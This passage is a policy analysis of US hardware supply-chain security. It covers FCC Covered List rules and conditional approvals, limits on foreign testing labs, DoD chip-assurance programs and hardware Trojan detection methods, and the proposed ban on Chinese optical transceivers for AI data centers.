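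The FCC emphasized that the chip can detect faces and that HiSilicon advertises it for surveillance. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr called the devices "potential spyware." But face detection is a common and openly advertised feature in security cameras, and the accounts of the decision mention no hidden function, so the refusals are not evidence that anyone tampered with the chip. They do show that the FCC can recognize a listed company's chip inside another company's product, which is often not possible with Section 889's paper inquiries.

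Manufacturers may find it harder to recognize such chips in advance. The Covered List includes subsidiaries and affiliates, but the FCC (2026) says that its published list of them is not comprehensive, so a manufacturer could check every supplier against it and still buy a prohibited part. Legal 500 reports that Huawei's 2023 filing on its subsidiaries, which the company has never updated, did not mention HiSilicon. The existing rules require listed companies to report subsidiaries that make finished equipment, but not those that make chips. For DJI and Autel, the restriction also covers joint ventures and companies that have licensing or technology-sharing agreements with them.

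### Industry's objections to the component rule

Trade associations said the term "logic-bearing" was too vague for companies to know what the FCC would prohibit. The FCC responded by adapting its existing definition of a digital device, which manufacturers already use, and giving examples of what it excludes. The resulting rule is much clearer, but it covers almost every modern chip.

CTIA, the wireless industry's association, argued that many such chips have nothing to do with routing users' data and should be exempt. The FCC replied that a compromised encryption chip might lie dormant for years and that a faulty component could disrupt communications without reading them. It also cited the Secure Networks Act, which covers equipment that can route or reveal data, equipment that could let someone disrupt a network remotely, and equipment that "otherwise" poses an unacceptable risk, a category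 that gives officials broad discretion.

Other companies said that they could not trace every part. The FCC considers the task manageable because only listed companies' components matter, and it points to the bills of materials that NIST recommends. But a bill of materials depends on accurate information from suppliers, and without a full list of the listed companies' affiliates, a company with an accurate bill may still be unable to tell whether a part is legal.

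The FCC acknowledged that compliance would cost money but judged that the security benefit outweighed the cost. It set a short deadline because it reasoned that a longer one would let manufacturers flood the market. It exempted applications already in progress.

### What a conditional approval requires

A manufacturer whose drone, router, inverter or robot falls into a foreign-produced category can apply through the FCC for a conditional approval. The FCC passes the application to DoD or the Department of Homeland Security. If either department determines that the product does not pose an unacceptable risk, the FCC must exempt it, and the manufacturer can then seek equipment authorization in the usual way.

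Applicants disclose their owners and investors, where they manufacture, and who supplies them. According to Kerai, of the testing company Nemko, they also disclose the origin of components and information about the product's cybersecurity. Applicants must also submit a plan to move production to the United States.

These approvals can be broad. The FCC notice of June 2026 shows that DoD had approved entire families of Netgear routers and cable modems until October 2027. Other approvals went to Nokia, Amazon's eero and several smaller companies. Most of the drone approvals expired at the end of 2026, while the router approvals ran for about eighteen months. An end date lets officials check whether a manufacturer has kept its promises, but leaves the manufacturer unsure whether it can sell the same product in two years.

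By late November 2026, 71 companies had received conditional approvals, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). The average review had fallen from 40 days to 24. The FCC said the approved companies had promised $4.4 billion in investment and 4,700 jobs, an average of about $62 million and 66 jobs per company. Carr credited the list with a "surge in investment in American manufacturing." The investment and job figures are promises, and companies may have planned some of the spending anyway.

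### What an approval says about security

A conditional approval is a finding that a product does not pose unacceptable risks, which sounds close to a security certificate. The departments can draw on intelligence that no private certifier has about a company's owners and suppliers. The disclosures could also reveal a problem that a radio test would miss, such as a factory that shares a building with a military contractor. A favorable finding by DoD gives some assurance to a buyer with no other information.

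But the requirements that Steptoe and Kerai describe consist of information and plans, and neither mentions sending the departments a device to examine. An official could spend much of a 24-day review working out who owns the suppliers of a large product family, and examining the firmware of every model would be a much bigger task. The departments may do technical work that they do not publish, but the FCC's list does not show which products they tested, if any.

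The onshoring plan is the oddest part of the evidence, because a plan to open a Texas factory in 2028 has no bearing on whether someone altered a router in Vietnam last month. It does give the government leverage over the company and, eventually, a factory that its inspectors can visit. However, a company with an excellent security record that doesn't want to build in the US may do worse than one with a mediocre record and a generous investment plan. National Law Review observes that bringing manufacturing back to the US is not usually the FCC's job, and The Verge asked whether the agency was "picking winners and losers."

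Carr responds that the two aims support each other, because the approvals exempt trusted producers while the list encourages companies to build in the United States. That may be true of the policy as a whole, but it does not help a buyer judge how much of a particular approval rests on security and how much on jobs.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies supports the list but says that DoD, the Department of Homeland Security and the FCC apply different standards to conditional approvals, which may slow the effort to secure supply chains.

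### Who runs the laboratories

In 2025 the FCC also stopped recognizing equipment-testing laboratories that foreign adversaries own or control, and by April 2026 it had removed or refused 23, according to an FCC news release. That month it created a faster review for products tested in the United States or in countries that have suitable agreements with it.

On October 29, 2026, the FCC moved from restricting laboratories by ownership to restricting them by location. From December 2028, it will recognize laboratories and certification bodies only in the United States and in "Reciprocal Economies," which have agreements to treat American laboratories on similar terms, according to Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026). The FCC found that 82.3 percent of testing in the previous year took place in China, which has no such agreement.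 US laboratories handled about 4 percent, according to The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*.

Carr warned that the laboratories see confidential information about products, often months before release, and might steal it or let insecure equipment through. The concern about theft is reasonable, because applicants hand over technical documents as well as samples. The FCC also argues that reciprocal agreements let it judge how well another government oversees its laboratories. Chinese experts quoted in *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, say the ban will raise costs and disrupt supply chains. Legal 500 warns that some laboratories may choose not to renew their recognition, which would reduce testing capacity before the deadline.

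The order should make test results more trustworthy, but the laboratories will still test for the same things. An honest engineer measuring a router's radio emissions is no more likely to notice a hidden circuit in Texas than in Suzhou. The FCC is considering extending the location rule to tests for SDoC products and strengthening checks on products already on the market. Checking products bought from ordinary shops would avoid relying on samples supplied by manufacturers, but inspectors would still have to look for tampering.

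### Too much power, or too little

Some affected companies dispute the FCC's authority. One Chinese manufacturer argued in October 2025 that the agency had no power to widen its import bans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Manufacturer Says FCC Lacks Authority to Expand Import Bans*. Hikvision has asked the D.C. Circuit to review the FCC's October 2025 order, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to the FCC. The FCC relies partly on the Communications Act, which lets it regulate radio devices in the public interest, and courts have accepted that national security is part of that interest. It is less clear whether this authority extends to a chip whose radio emissions are harmless. The FCC argues that it does because every chip covered by the rule operates at frequencies the agency regulates.

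A manufacturer that believes officials have put its product in the wrong category may also struggle to have its case heard. According to the analysis on Mondaq, a bureau within the FCC issues the updates, and the agency has argued in court that companies must appeal to the full commission before they sue. Supporters see this as a way to keep security decisions from being overturned in court, but it also means a mistaken definition can last for months unless officials correct it themselves, as DoD did with inverters.

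The list can also weaken security. Under the rules from October 2025, a company could not change a previously authorized device once it became covered, even to fix a weakness in its firmware. The FCC had to waive this rule for drones in January 2026 and for routers in March, and it later extended the waivers into 2029. Hardware changes need separate permission. In October 2026, Intel became the first company to get such a waiver for robots already in use, the automated vehicles in its factories.

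The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that the FCC should have gone further. In its August 2026 comments, the foundation says that thousands of authorized devices with listed companies' components are still installed across the country. It had urged the FCC to ban every component from a listed company. The FCC replied that nails, paint and glue pose no particular threat, and that its authority covers devices that can cause radio interference. Even so, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the FCC's pending proposals include a ban on all such components, along with detailed bills of materials and the register of SDoC products.

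### What an authorization certifies

An FCC authorization makes the precise technical claim that a model meets limits on radio emissions, which another laboratory could check by repeating the tests. It also makes a much weaker security claim, that the product falls outside the Covered List. A buyer can infer that the product doesn't come from certain companies or contain their chips and, in a few categories, that it passes the test for domestic production, but no one certifies that it is free of implants.

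An FCC authorization covers a model and every unit that matches it. Those units all carry the same FCC ID, so a customs officer who checked the ID on a crate of altered routers would find it valid.

Laboratory measurements support the emissions claim, at least for certified devices. The security claim relies on the government's evidence about companies and categories of equipment, and on the applicant's statement about its own product. The government may have strong intelligence, but its published reasons are general. The applicant may have checked every chip or only asked its suppliers.

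Outside firms review certified products, but the manufacturer chooses and pays those firms. The Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC) route relies entirely on self-declaration. Decisions about what to list are more independent, since national security officials make them and the affected companies have no vote. But the government also wants new factories, and in a conditional approval it weighs a company's investment plan along with its security.

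A new entry on the list does not automatically withdraw earlier authorizations, so the FCC must make a separate decision to act against existing models. Companies must seek renewal when a conditional approval expires. Ordinary equipment authorizations have no expiration date, though the FCC has proposed adding one.

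## Testing the hardware instead of the supplier

An altered router with a genuine FCC ID would also satisfy Section 889 and any FASCSA order, because none of these checks requires anyone to open the device. Since about 2020, DoD has been trying to fill that gap with evidence about the chips themselves, regardless of who made them.

### The case for examining the item

A buyer worried about tampering wants to know whether a particular device has been altered. Facts about the maker, such as who owns it or whether its staff have clearances, can only help predict that. Comparing a chip with its design could expose an unwanted circuit whether a bribed technician or an engineer with a spotless record added it.

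Officials who favored this approach were partly worried about insiders. Mark Lewis, the DoD official who declared in May 2020 that the trusted foundry model had failed, said the biggest threats often came from people "inside the fence line, behind the guards" (Lopez 2020). He added that chips from trusted foundries were in some cases two generations behind the commercial state of the art.

Testing also lets a buyer use suppliers that would never accept DoD's conditions for accreditation. In 2022 a congressional committee asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to review DoD's plans, and she assembled 27 experts from government, industry and universities. The panel concluded in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) that most chips in DoD systems are commercial products and that DoD can meet its needs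 only through the commercial supply chain.

A second laboratory can repeat a hardware test, but buyers cannot repeat a background investigation, and outsiders usually cannot see the intelligence behind an exclusion order. A supplier under suspicion could also use test results to defend itself, although they would not rule out a hostile government later ordering it to send out malicious firmware.

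All of this assumes that the tests work. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that they did not work well enough for DoD to rely on, so whether they do now depends largely on how much they have improved since then.

### From "zero trust" to "quantifiable assurance"

A Department of Defense (DoD) budget document for fiscal 2018 describes work on other ways of assuring chips, so that more programs could use advanced commercial technology. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 then required DoD to set security standards by January 1, 2021, for the chips it buys, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. In 2023 Coleman's panel found that the work was still unfinished.

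Lewis called the new approach "zero trust," a term from network security. A zero-trust network checks every request, even one from inside the organization. For chips, this meant DoD would assume nothing it bought was safe until someone had validated it. Chesebrough, who handles outreach for DMEA, accepts the principle as a complement to trusted suppliers but notes that hardware supply chains are different. Nobody can re-examine billions of transistors each time a chip changes hands, the way a network can recheck a password. NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021) called the concept "controversial."

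In October 2020 the DoD Office of Inspector General announced an evaluation of the move to a "Zero-Trust" model, but in its 2022 report it called the model "quantifiable assurance." Under this approach, DoD would use data that chipmakers already collect to keep their production lines running well. An unexplained delay in a batch of wafers, for example, might have given somebody time to tamper with it. Records could also show that a factory had treated DoD's batch differently from others or made more chips than DoD ordered.

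Coleman's panel said that accreditation depends on trusting humans, while this approach depends on trusting data. The difference is smaller than that suggests, because the people who run the foundry produce the data. Production records could expose one dishonest technician, but managers cooperating with a hostile state could supply clean records. Only examining the finished chip would avoid relying on the foundry's records.

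DoD tried the approach on a chip for military GPS receivers. No accredited supplier offered the manufacturing process the chip needed, and senior officials refused to waive the accreditation rule. The program then proposed its own protections and argued that the chip should not fall under arms export controls, since it would contain no military features until after manufacture. Officials approved the plan as a pilot, but getting access to the technology took more than two years. Reviewers could not fully rebuild and check the design because licensing terms kept some outside firms' design blocks out of the files they received.

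A larger pilot, led by Microsoft, took three defense chips through design at BAE and Raytheon and manufacture at Intel and GlobalFoundries. Both foundries supplied the data DoD requested, and reviewers found some previously undetected vulnerabilities. But data formats varied, much of the reporting was manual, and the volume of data made analysis daunting. The pilot tested only the lowest level of assurance and left out packaging.

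Coleman's panel judged the method promising but still at the prototype stage in August 2023. It also rejected the name, finding that assurance "cannot be measured or quantified," although experts can evaluate evidence for it. The congressional committee feared that DoD had set an impossible standard by refusing to plan a transition until someone had proved the new method, since nobody can prove that any security model works. DoD had never demanded comparable proof from the trusted foundries.

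### Three levels of assurance

The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) is a group of DoD organizations, including the National Security Agency (NSA), whose laboratories study the security of chips. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sets out JFAC's three levels of assurance for custom chips and for field programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which buyers configure after manufacture.

A program first considers how much harm would follow if its system failed or an adversary took it over. That determines the level, and the level determines which attacks the program must defend against:

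| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the system fails | Military capability suffers, but essential operations continue | Grave harm, though backups exist | Extremely grave harm, possibly a threat to the nation's existence |
| Attacker's effort | Up to about six person-years | Up to 50 person-years | A national program |
| Attacker's access | One easy point, such as an employee without a clearance | One difficult point, such as a cleared employee, or several easy ones | Several difficult points |
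| Attack's effect | Disables or takes over the system on command | Creates a weakness for later use, or affects only some systems | Degrades performance, or is hard to control |

Each level includes the defenses of the levels below it. Level 1 covers attacks that are cheap and useful to the attacker, because those are the most likely. Level 3 adds attacks that are very expensive or have unpredictable results.

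This ordering makes sense for a missile but fits AI training less well. Quiet corruption of a cluster's arithmetic could harm a developer more than an obvious shutdown, but it would probably count as degrading performance, which programs have to consider only at Level 3.

A program can assign a lower level to less important parts, but NSA warns against doing so merely because a part has a minor function. A networked component should not have a lower level than anything it can reach through a trusted or unfiltered connection. In a training cluster, this rule would tend to raise network cards and baseboard management controllers to the accelerators' level.

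The levels still rely partly on vetting people, since a cleared employee counts as a more difficult point of access than an uncleared one. But NSA acknowledges in a footnote that the government has no specific way to assess whether a person is likely to commit sabotage. It considers redundancy, such as having a second person do the same check, an equally valid safeguard.

A program reaches a level by applying safeguards from a guide for that level and type of chip. These include screening for counterfeits, reviewing design code bought from other firms, and using cryptographic identifiers to detect substitutes. At the higher levels, laboratories may also screen devices or evaluate a chip family and its maker's practices. Many safeguards control design and purchasing, so a chip can reach a level without anyone opening a sample.

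The set of guides is incomplete. By late November 2026, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* listed FPGA guides for all three levels, with the Level 1 guide updated in May 2024. For other custom chips it listed a Level 1 guide and a catalog of threats, both dated August 25, 2026. The catalog groups threats into 18 categories, and NSA plans guides for the two higher levels, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. In 2022 NSA also expected guides for off-the-shelf chips, but the 2026 list had none.

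Accelerators that anyone can buy are off-the-shelf chips, which currently have no guide. The new custom-chip guide would not fit them well either. According to Rambus, a company that sells security designs for chips, it mainly covers packages containing a single piece of silicon and leaves out firmware. Leading accelerators usually put memory and processor silicon in one package. Rambus also notes that the guide keeps the accreditation rule for DoD's custom chips, so the levels supplement accreditation.

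### Electrical tests and side channels

Chipmakers test chips before selling them by sending in patterns of electrical signals and checking the outputs, mainly to catch manufacturing defects such as broken wires. A chip with a dormant implant can pass because it gives correct outputs until something triggers the implant. Trying every input is impractical because a circuit with only 64 input lines has 2^64 possible combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. Real chips also have memory, so an output may depend on the order of earlier inputs.

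Side-channel comparison measures physical effects such as power use, heat and electromagnetic emissions, because an added circuit may draw a little current even when it isn't changing the chip's output. Laboratories first need a reference, often called a golden chip. They measure a few chips, take those chips apart to confirm that they match the design, and then compare the measurements with those of the other chips. This destroys only a few samples.

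Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed this method in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). In computer simulations, they could detect added circuits that were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. That would not be enough for a modern accelerator. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, so an addition 10,000 times smaller would still have 8 million. A much smaller implant could be lost among the normal differences between chips. Agrawal and colleagues said that finding smaller implants in complex chips would require changes to how engineers design the chips.

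If someone had altered every chip in a batch in the same way, comparing the chips with one another would not reveal the alteration. Comparing them with a reference, or "golden", chip works only if the laboratory has confirmed that the golden chip is sound.

### Looking inside

An ordinary X-ray machine can show extra components on a circuit board or unexpected silicon in a package without damaging either, but showing individual transistors takes a more powerful X-ray source. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Aidukas and colleagues imaged a commercial 7 nm chip at a resolution of 4 nanometers. They used a tiny sample cut from the chip, so the method is far from ready to scan whole accelerators as they arrive at a data center.

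The established method is to remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and use software to compare the images with the design file. Waite, Schaffranek and colleagues (2020) did this with a small communications chip made at 130 nm, and reconstructed its layout and circuit from the images. They found fill cells that were absent from the reference design. Fill cells are normally harmless padding that keeps a layout even, so a laboratory has to explain each difference it finds, ideally with help from the designer or the foundry.

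The best-known public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos, Becker and colleagues. They used four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Because the chips already existed, the red team made small changes to the design files instead, creating mismatches like those a tampered chip would produce. The blue team, which did not know where the changes were, took thousands of electron-microscope images of the chips and looked for differences from the design files in the standard cells, the small building blocks that perform logic.

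The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all of those in the three older chips. It missed three at 28 nm, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The software raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

These results partly counter the Defense Science Board's pessimism. A university team with the correct design files can find quite small changes in chips made at 28 nm, a process still in wide use. But a change in a file only approximates a real implant, and accelerators are far denser than 28 nm chips. At the same false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms to review. Coleman's panel concluded that national security agencies lacked the tools, techniques and workforce to deal comprehensively with the most advanced chips.

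Some changes also take more effort to see. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara et al., 2014) showed that an electron microscope could reveal differences in the impurities that give transistors their electrical properties, which earlier researchers had expected to be invisible. But the relevant layer needed up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer.

Even a perfect comparison would show only that the chip matches the design file, so it would miss a hidden circuit inserted in the design. Coleman's panel rated the tampering risk as high for design, packaging, testing after manufacture, and configuration, but medium-low for mask making and wafer fabrication. Taking chips apart therefore works best for detecting tampering at the stages the panel considered least risky. The panel thought tampering at an advanced factory would be extremely difficult to hide. This is persuasive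 for a lone attacker, but less so for a government that has the cooperation of the factory's managers.

A buyer also needs the design file. Commercial accelerator makers guard these files closely, and much of the design may belong to other firms. The military GPS program struggled to get complete files even though it was paying for the chip.

### Firmware and device attestation

Checking firmware is cheaper. A technician runs the code through a hash function, which produces a short value that changes if even one bit of the code changes. If the value matches that of the maker's official release, the code is almost certainly identical. The test can expose firmware that someone altered in transit, but not a backdoor or an ordinary flaw in the official release.

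The technician also needs a reliable way to read the firmware, because altered firmware that reports its own hash could give the expected value. The technician can read the storage chip directly with separate equipment, or a protected circuit in the device can measure the firmware before it runs.

In device attestation, a verifier sends the device a random number, and the device returns its firmware measurements along with that number, signed with a secret key that the maker associated with the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's records and the measurements against the approved values. Recent Nvidia data center accelerators support this process, so a cluster's operator could in principle check every accelerator automatically each time it starts up.

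A valid attestation report is good evidence that a chip with the right key is running approved firmware. It does not show whether the circuit that produced it is sound, or whether someone added a component elsewhere on the board. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that an attacker with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract attestation keys from current Intel processors and then produce false reports that passed verification. The attack could also undermine protections for work on Nvidia accelerators. Operators therefore still need to know who has had access to their servers.

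### Checking a delivered computer against its record

NIST's practice guide on delivered computers, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34, 2022), combines several of these checks. NIST built a demonstration covering laptops and servers, with equipment from companies including Dell, HP, HPE and Intel.

At the factory, the manufacturer makes and signs a list of the computer's components, often with their serial numbers. It ties the list to a security chip inside the computer, so that nobody can pass the list off as another machine's. When the computer arrives, the buyer's software reads the components and compares them with the signed list. The buyer then repeats the checks while the computer is in use, partly to catch unexpected changes to components or firmware.

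Checking a computer's parts against the manufacturer's signed list, which the industry calls a platform certificate, works well against someone who swaps a drive or memory module in transit. It is weaker against an attacker who adds a part that never identifies itself to the computer, because the software would still find everything on the list. A component might also report a false serial number. The certificate is also the manufacturer's own statement about what it built, so if a factory installed a compromised part, the list would include that part and the computer would match it.

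### How many accelerators to inspect

Operators can check firmware on every machine, but they cannot take every accelerator apart. Suppose a buyer receives 100,000 accelerators and inspects a random sample. If *N* is the number delivered, *n* the number inspected and *k* the number altered, the chance of missing every altered unit is approximately (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. The table shows how many inspections give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

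| Altered units among 100,000 | Inspections needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| All | 1 |

If 100 units in a delivery of 100,000 were altered, a random sample of 3,000 would contain three of them on average, and the chance of missing them all would be a little under 5 percent. If only one unit were altered, the buyer would have to inspect 95 percent of the delivery to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

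These figures assume that an inspection never misses an alteration. If inspectors caught only half of the altered units they examined, they would need about 5,900 inspections for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 100 altered units. If they caught 90 percent and only one unit was altered, even inspecting all 100,000 accelerators would not give them a 95 percent chance of finding it. The sample must also be random. A supplier that knew which crates the inspectors would open could keep altered units out of them, so the buyer should choose the units after delivery.

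Destructive testing makes the result worse. If an accelerator cost $30,000, taking apart 3,000 would cost $90 million in hardware alone, and a laboratory that finished one a week would need 58 years. To look for a single altered unit, the buyer would have to destroy 95,000 accelerators to protect the remaining 5,000, and if the inspectors found nothing, any altered unit would be among those 5,000.

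Sampling therefore works much better against some attacks than others. An altered mask affects every chip made with it, so a laboratory might need to open only a few. But if somebody intercepts one crate, they may alter only a handful of units, which a sample will probably miss. Against that attacker, a buyer would do better with checks it can run on every unit, such as attestation, firmware comparison and X-rays of boards, along with records of who handled the crate. Coleman's panel similarly called the choice between trusted foundries and quantifiable assurance a "false dichotomy." It saw trusted foundries mainly as a way to protect secrets, and quantifiable assurance mainly as a way to check that nobody had altered a chip.

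### A test result as a certificate

A laboratory can certify specific claims, such as that a chip's logic cells match a particular design file or that a server's firmware matches a named release, but it cannot truthfully certify that a device contains no implant. Coleman's panel drew a similar lesson from the Microsoft-led pilot, saying that defense contractors should stop thinking of the data they submit as pass or fail, because the program office will use it to estimate the remaining risk. To be accurate, a certificate would therefore have to state which test the laboratory used and how often that test misses alterations.

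Attestation and firmware checks cover individual devices. Destructive tests ruin the chips they are used on, so a certificate for the rest of the batch would rely on inference from the tested sample. That inference would be weak if tampering might have affected only a few units.

Testing the hardware itself provides the most direct evidence of any approach. But nearly every test compares the device with a reference, such as a design file, an official firmware release, a golden chip or a manufacturer's list of parts. If the reference is corrupted, a laboratory that trusts it will certify hardware with the same corruption.

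Independent laboratories could run the tests without relying on the supplier's word, if the supplier gave them the reference material. Under DoD's levels, however, the program buying the chip decides which level it needs and arranges its own safeguards, and JFAC is available to advise. Coleman's panel found that JFAC lacked the resources to provide enough of this support and that many programs did not know what its laboratories could do.

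A test result also covers only the device as it was on the day of the test. An accelerator's silicon will not change afterwards, but a technician may replace the board around it, and firmware may be updated several times a year. Operators can repeat attestation automatically, but physical inspections would have to be repeated after each repair. If researchers later showed that a test could miss a certain kind of implant, the certifier would need a record of which serial numbers it had certified based on that test, so it could withdraw their certificates.

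## Does a part's origin show whether it is safe? The dispute over Chinese optical transceivers

A laboratory runs the same tests on a chip whoever made it, but officials who bar suppliers start with the maker or the country of production and may never open the product. In 2026 the US government began drafting a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, the pluggable modules that link machines across a data center. Some data centers need millions of them, and Chinese companies make most of the world's supply. The proposal would extend the Covered List to the networks that carry AI training traffic, so it matters how well a module's origin predicts whether it is safe.

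### Inside a transceiver

Machines in the same rack usually exchange data over copper cables. Over longer distances, fast signals in copper blur into one another, so links between racks use optical fiber with a transceiver at each end. Quinn, who covers technology for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the parts of a typical transceiver. A laser produces the outgoing light, and a detector turns incoming light into an electrical current. A digital signal processor cleans up the signal as it passes between the fiber and the switch, the device that directs traffic among the machines. A microcontroller, a very small computer, sets the laser, controls the signal processor and reports to the switch.

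The microcontroller runs its own firmware and communicates with the switch through a management interface, a slow connection separate from the one that carries the data. The switch uses this interface to read the module's temperature and laser power and, in many modules, to load new firmware. Quinn quotes the research firm Cignal AI as saying the module has no "external management connection."

The maker of a home router can often update it over the internet. If Beijing ordered a transceiver maker to distribute malicious firmware, however, the data center's operator would still have to install it and could test it first. The order could do more harm at the factory, where the company loads the original firmware, because a new shipment could then contain code that earlier shipments did not.

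### What a compromised module could do

Officials fear that Chinese companies could use transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt service. Encryption reduces some of these risks more than others. If a switch or network card encrypts traffic before passing it on, the transceiver handles only scrambled data. Link encryption normally also attaches an authentication code, which nobody can compute without the key, so the receiver can detect and discard altered data.

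| Attacker's aim | Encrypted and authenticated traffic | Unencrypted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Read training data or weights | Module sees only scrambled data | Possible in principle, but hard to store the data or send it out |
| Alter data unnoticed | Receiver rejects the altered data | Possible in principle with a specially designed signal processor |
| Cut or degrade the link | Possible | Possible |
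| Infect the switch | Requires a flaw in the switch's software | Requires a flaw in the switch's software |

Quinn considers disruption the only plausible danger, partly because the largest cloud companies encrypt traffic before it reaches the module. Quinn cites Microsoft's statement that its cloud service, Azure, encrypts all traffic within and between regions by default. That is reassuring about ordinary cloud traffic, but the accelerators in a training cluster usually exchange results over a separate high-speed network, which an operator may leave unencrypted to avoid extra cost and delay. It is unclear from Microsoft's statement whether the company encrypts that network, and other AI developers make their own choices.

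Quinn also writes that a module could not read the bits it transmits, remember them or send them anywhere. That is too strong for unencrypted traffic, because the signal processor handles every bit and an attacker could design one that copies some of them. A transceiver would still be a poor tool for stealing a model's weights. An 800-gigabit module, a common type in AI clusters, passes up to 100 gigabytes a second in each direction, so a megabyte of spare memory would fill in about ten microseconds. To get data out, the module would have to disguise it as normal traffic, and another machine would have to forward it beyond the building.

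Corrupting a training run might be a more realistic use of the same access. Network equipment adds a checksum to each packet to catch accidental errors, but an attacker who controlled the signal processor could change a number and recompute the checksum. Altering the microcontroller's firmware would probably not be enough, because the microcontroller does not normally process the traffic. Chinese manufacturers buy most of their signal processors from American companies such as Marvell and Broadcom, according to *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, an analysis in the Chinese semiconductor trade publication 半导体产业纵横. A Chinese module maker that wanted to alter traffic would therefore usually need to replace or subvert another company's chip.

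Disruption is much easier, since the microcontroller can switch off the laser, and encryption does not prevent this. Data centers routinely replace failed modules, and a single failure does little harm. But if thousands of modules of the same model failed at once, they could halt a training run, and spares from the same maker might fail too.

A malware attack is less likely. A module would have to send the switch malformed data that exploited an existing flaw in the switch's software, and Quinn says nobody has documented such an attack through a transceiver.

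### From draft ban to lobbying campaign

The Trump administration had earlier considered restricting sales of Chinese data center equipment, but it shelved the idea ahead of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned for April 2026, according to The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*. In July the FCC adopted its rule on components from listed companies, but the biggest Chinese transceiver makers were not on the Covered List, so the rule did not stop their sales.

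On August 4, Reuters reported in *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) that the FCC was working on a ban on imports of new Chinese models. Four unnamed sources said that officials hoped to publish the plan by the end of the year, but that the agency could still change or drop it. Three industry officials separately confirmed the deliberations to POLITICO and worried about how much the ban would cover (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026, *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*).

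Investors reacted immediately. Hindustan Times' *Why is the US planning to ban new Chinese data center models?* reported that shares in American suppliers rose, with gains of 7 percent for Lumentum, 11 percent for Coherent and 18 percent for Applied Optoelectronics. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese optical companies tried to calm their shareholders after the $19.1 billion sell-off. By August 7, shares in Zhongji Innolight, the world's largest transceiver maker, had fallen 10 percent, Quinn reports. Investors were betting that American companies would take over Chinese companies' orders, a view Quinn considers too simple.

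On August 13 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include cloud and optics companies, asked the FCC not to add transceivers or any foreign transceiver company to the Covered List. It argued that supply disruptions would slow data center construction. Microsoft and a handful of other firms also lobbied privately, meeting officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council a few weeks after the August story, according to Reuters' *Microsoft presses Trump admin to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026). ITI's general counsel, John Miller, told Reuters that cloud companies had already bought many of their AI chips, which "could just sit there" without transceivers to connect them.

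Some members of Congress wanted to act sooner. In September a bipartisan group introduced a bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive government systems, according to *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026), a fuller copy of the Reuters story. In October, the story says, Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering a possible compromise, a ban only on modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second, four times the speed of an 800-gigabit module. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed this. Manufacturers do not expect to mass-produce these modules until 2028, and widespread installation would follow in 2029.

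A 3.2-terabit limit would not affect current purchases and would give American suppliers time to expand. It would also clarify the phrase "new models." According to *美国拟禁止进口中国新款光模块，影响几何？*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), the 800-gigabit modules already on sale would clearly escape the ban, but it was uncertain whether the first 1.6-terabit models would count as new. The limit makes little sense as protection against tampering, however, because data centers would keep installing Chinese modules at today's speeds. It is easier to justify as a way of moving future production.

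*Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), another Reuters story, republished by AsiaOne, reported on November 18 that the administration planned to press ahead. By the end of November, the administration had still not formally announced a ban, according to *美限制陸光通訊產業陰影下 陸光晶片巨頭年內四度擴產* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

### What the security case rests on

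Supporters of a ban want to act before Chinese modules spread further. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the Washington advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk" and that the United States should secure the data center supply chain from the start. The precedent is Huawei, whose equipment American telephone networks installed before the government decided not to trust it. Removing that equipment has been slow and expensive and is still unfinished, according to *美国被曝拟禁止进口中国新型号光模块* (2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet Guancha (观察者网).

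China's intelligence law gives the state power over Innolight just as it does over Huawei. In June 2026 DoD added Innolight to its list of companies it says support the Chinese military. Innolight denies this. The listing restricts DoD's own purchases, but supporters of a ban cite it as a reason to go further. The House Select Committee on China said a company on the list "should not be wiring America's data centers."

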